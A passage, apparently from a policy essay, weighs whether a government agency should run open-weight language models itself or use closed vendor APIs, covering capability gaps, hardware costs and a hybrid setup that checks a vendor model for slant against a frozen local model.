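The main drawback of running the model oneself is lower capability. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and many of them come from Chinese developers, which may rule them out for a US agency. The gap probably matters little for sorting correspondence or summarising consultation responses. In a long analysis of a complicated bill, however, the weaker model may miss options that the stronger one would have found, which leaves a minister no better off than if slant had kept them out. The agency should test both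 models on its own tasks before it decides.

Hardware is expensive as well. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 27 gigabytes and fits on one large graphics processor. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each just to store it. Redbox's 30,000 messages a week average only about 12 a minute, even if they all arrive in a 40-hour working week. Equipment for a very large model would sit idle every night and weekend, whereas an API customer pays only for the answers it gets.

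An agency could use a closed model for most drafting and run a smaller open-weight model on its own servers for subjects in which the vendor has a stake, such as AI regulation or cloud procurement. The vendor couldn't change the open-weight model. If the agency also left it unchanged, any new difference between the two models' answers to a stored set of prompts would have to come from the vendor's side.
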